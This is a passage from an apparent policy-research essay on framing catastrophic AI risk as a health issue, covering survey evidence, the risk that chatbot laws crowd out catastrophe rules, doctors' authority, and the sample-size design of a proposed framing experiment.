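Supporters of a health frame can point to a comparison that voters already accept. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 68% preferred a formal review of advanced AI, like the one for new drugs, and 20% preferred a light touch. On a separate question, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported formal review before release. The argument from drugs is that companies should show a product is safe before they sell it. A doctor could make this argument without claiming to know how likely a catastrophe is.

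The comparison with drugs may have added little. On another question in the same survey, which didn't mention drugs, 65% of people chose required government review over voluntary review. The two questions differ too much to tell whether the 3-point gap is meaningful.

Health messages about climate change have rarely done worse than other messages at building support for policy, and have sometimes done better. A campaign group that already plans to publish a leaflet about engineered viruses therefore has little to lose by asking a doctor to write it. Even if the leaflet changed few minds, it might interest a health ministry or medical association that had ignored AI.

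A health frame can add little to public support for AI safety policies, because that support is already high. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Participants in the Engagious groups supported all six policies they heard about, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. But the public gives AI safety low priority, and the climate experiments provide little evidence that a health frame makes people write letters, sign petitions or change their votes.

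People may also find the central claim surprising, because respondents to the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey expected AI to do the most good in biosecurity and pandemic prevention. But this optimism may have limits, since the American participants in the dial tests didn't believe many of the claims in a pro-AI script about rapidly improving health and longevity.

A health frame seems worth trying for biological weapons, because health experts can contribute their knowledge of outbreaks. For loss of control over AI, it mostly adds doctors' endorsement rather than relevant knowledge.

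### Would rules on chatbots crowd out rules on catastrophe?

A health message could also prompt laws that don't address catastrophic risk. If doctors warn that AI threatens health, legislators might respond with age limits for chatbots and safety checks on diagnostic software. Both laws could save lives, but neither would affect a model that can help someone design a virus. If legislators then believed they had dealt with AI, the campaign would have made the larger danger harder to address.

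The best experimental evidence on whether one worry about AI displaces another comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Participants read five news headlines with short summaries about either extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. In the first of three studies, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and of its capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points. Concern about catastrophe therefore seemed to spread to present harms.

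The spread was weaker in the third study, at 0.12 points, and no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In the second study, people who saw the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed significance after the same correction. The third study found no such fall. Together, the three studies make a large distraction effect unlikely.

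Hoes and Gilardi's results, though, are reassuring about the worry that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The worry about a health frame is the reverse, that talk of chatbots will distract people from extinction. One group in their experiment read only about present harms, and the data are public, so somebody could check for this without running a new experiment.

Other evidence weakly suggests that concern about one AI risk carries over to others. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who feared that AI might become uncontrollable were also more concerned about misinformation and insufficient regulation. This correlation may arise because anxious people worry about everything. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that attention to immediate AI harms has not declined, and has sometimes grown, alongside discussion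 of existential risk. This evidence concerns whether discussing existential risk affects attention to immediate harms, not whether discussing immediate harms affects concern about existential risk.

Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people describe AI in human terms, points out in discussing this result that individuals can worry about two things at once more easily than a parliament can pass two laws. Even if survey respondents approve of ten AI laws, a committee may have time for only one.

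The AI Policy Institute's survey gives some idea of how people react when offered a milder option. The table shows support for two bans, each of which respondents compared with two alternatives.

| Ban | Support when the alternative was no AI rules | Support when the alternative included safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe | 63% | 21% |
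| A ban on local data centres | 57% | 38% |

Many people who favoured a ban switched to safety rules when given the option. In the first comparison, those rules explicitly covered biological weapons and loss of human control, so people were not quite substituting one harm for another. But the switch suggests that voters might accept a law on chatbots as an answer to their worries about AI, particularly if nobody told them what the law left out. Similarly, the 1965 law that required a mild warning label on cigarettes prevented states from imposing stronger rules.

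Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday worries about AI can also produce rules against catastrophe. That probably depends on which rules are adopted. Unlike an age limit, a duty to report serious incidents or to let outsiders test a model before release applies to a company's most powerful systems, whatever harm prompted the law. Campaigners who use a present harm to win attention therefore need to ask for these broader rules from the start.

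### Should doctors lend their authority to a forecast?

Patients trust doctors because of what doctors know about illness, so a doctor who warns of extinction may be using that trust to persuade people about a subject outside medicine, and the audience may not notice. The headline of IFLScience's *Global Experts Identify 17 “Catastrophic” Threats To Human Health This Century* (2026), an article on the Lancet Commission, credits "global experts" with identifying two threats that could cause extinction. A reader might assume that the doctors assessed the danger from AI themselves, but the Commission relied on other people's forecasts.

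This matters beyond AI. If the forecasts turned out badly wrong, people might become less willing to believe doctors about vaccines.

The usual reply is that prevention is part of a doctor's job. Physicians don't wait for a disease to spread before they recommend a vaccine, and those who campaigned against nuclear war were not experts on missiles or diplomacy. In *Mind the (widening) gap*, del Rey Puech, Payne and colleagues apply prevention, among other principles, to argue that public health workers must engage with AI. Kelly (2024) argues in *Three key misconceptions in the debate about AI and existential risk* that society should tackle every credible existential threat in parallel. Physicians for Social Responsibility, an American group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, featured the article.

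Kelly assumes that the threat is credible, but doctors lack the expertise to judge that. The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because doctors in the 1980s could describe the injuries from Hiroshima, and everybody agreed that the weapons existed and worked. Those doctors made a medical judgement, that no health service could cope with a nuclear war, and left the probability of war to others.

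Doctors can treat AI in much the same way. They can say from their own knowledge what an engineered epidemic would do to a hospital and which preparations would save lives. When they discuss how likely AI is to make one possible, they can cite AI researchers by name and admit that the estimates vary widely. The duty to prevent harm is a good reason to speak about a danger that might be real, but it doesn't turn AI researchers' forecasts into medical findings. If doctors stayed silent, the public would lose most of the people who could explain mass casualties to them.

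### What campaigners can take from the evidence

Some of the older findings are strong enough to act on now. Others are worth following only until someone tests them on AI.

| Advice | Finding behind it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expect a new emphasis to shift opinion by a few points at most | Successful climate messages shifted attitudes by 1 to 4 points | Firm |
| Test a draft against a good rival message as well as against no message | Climate health messages often beat silence but beat environmental messages less consistently | Firm |
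| Ask for a specific action and measure whether people take it | Health messages on climate did no better than environmental ones at winning petition signatures, and sometimes did worse | Firm for climate, tentative for AI |
| Prefer an engineered epidemic to extinction in general as the subject of a health message | Extinction ranked last of six themes in the American test, and people fear misuse more than autonomous AI | Tentative |
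| Begin with a real incident | Catastrophe seemed more plausible to Engagious' groups after the Hugging Face story | Tentative |
| Name the rule that covers catastrophic risk | Support for bans fell sharply when people could choose safety rules instead | Tentative |
| Let doctors describe the harm and AI researchers its likelihood | Trust in doctors is high, but nobody has shown that it extends to AI forecasts | Tentative |

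The advice about petitions may not apply to AI, because a health message about AI would be newer to readers. The advice on extinction is for doctors who can choose their subject, and does not mean they should hide the worst case from people who ask about it.

### The missing experiment

To find out what a health frame adds, researchers could give three groups of people different descriptions of the same danger, such as a virus designed with AI's help. Each description would contain the same facts about what AI can do, how many people might die and which safety tests could prevent those deaths. The health version would emphasise patients, hospitals and prevention, the security version attackers and defence, and the extinction version the survival of humanity. A fourth group would read nothing, for comparison.

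The texts should be equally long, clear and alarming. Tone matters because, in an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about AI catastrophe raised perceived risk the most, but a hopeful one increased support for regulation more. FrameWorks Institute ran interviews and a pilot survey before its main experiments on AI messages. A similar pilot here could show whether readers find one text less believable than the others.

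Researchers would randomly attribute each text to a doctor, an AI researcher or no one. The nine resulting combinations would let them measure the effect of the messenger separately from that of the frame.

The number of people a study needs depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect. For a comparison between two equal groups, the number in each is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*², where *d* is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With *d* = 0.1, each group needs about 1,570 people, so a study with four groups needs about 6,280. That is only about 30% more than the 4,800 in Hoes and Gilardi's third study.

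With 1,570 people per frame, about 523 would read each combination of frame and messenger. Each messenger would also have about 1,570 readers across the three frames, so the study could compare a doctor with an AI researcher as sensitively as it compares frames. But it would need about 3,140 readers per combination to detect whether a doctor helps the health text 0.1 standard deviations more than the security text.

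Detecting a difference between parties takes a larger sample than detecting an overall effect. Researchers would have to measure the effect separately among Democrats and Republicans, then subtract one from the other. Each estimate comes from only half the sample, and the difference combines the errors in both. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many people, about 12,560 instead of 3,140, even if everyone belongs to one of two equally large parties.

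| What researchers want to detect | People per group at the start | Total for four groups |
|---|---|---|
| An effect of 0.1 standard deviations on the first day | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| The same effect at a follow-up to which 59% return | 2,660 | 10,640 |
| Half that effect at the same follow-up | 10,640 | 42,600 |
| A party difference of 0.1 on the first day | 6,280 | 25,100 |

The 59% return rate comes from Kotcher's study of climate messages. If only a quarter of participants returned, as in the large comparison by Goldwert and colleagues, the study in the second row would need about 25,100 people.

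A realistic budget might cover that second row. It would be enough to show whether the messages work at all, but perhaps not whether the health frame works better than the security frame. Changing the emphasis may shift support by only a point or two, whereas an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is almost 5 percentage points on a question with 60% support. If support were the same under both frames on the first day, with 2,660 people in each group, researchers could rule out an advantage of more than about 2.6 points for either frame. That would still help a campaigner decide whether the choice of frame is worth arguing about.

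The follow-up survey, two or three weeks later, would begin with the same questions as the first. Everyone would then read a counter-frame and answer the questions again. The obvious choice is the claim, made by both President Trump and Senator Ted Cruz, that regulation would let China overtake the United States in AI. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (2026) reports that American voters preferred rules even when asked to weigh them against that risk, but nobody in that survey had first read a health message. Showing the counter-frame at the end would require no extra participants, though some people would repeat the answers they had just given.

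The choice of questions matters as much as the sample size. If researchers asked only whether people approve of safety standards, almost everyone would already say yes. They could instead ask people to divide 100 points, representing a parliament's time, among rules for chatbots, medical AI, biological misuse and loss of control. Giving more time to one problem would then mean taking it from another, so the answers could show substitution. A fifth group, reading about psychological harm from chatbots, would test the worry directly and require about 2,660 more people.

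Offering participants a real petition for each kind of rule would show whether the framing affected behaviour. The experiment would also need to be repeated with a message about loss of control, because a health frame that works for a virus might add nothing when the threat isn't medical.
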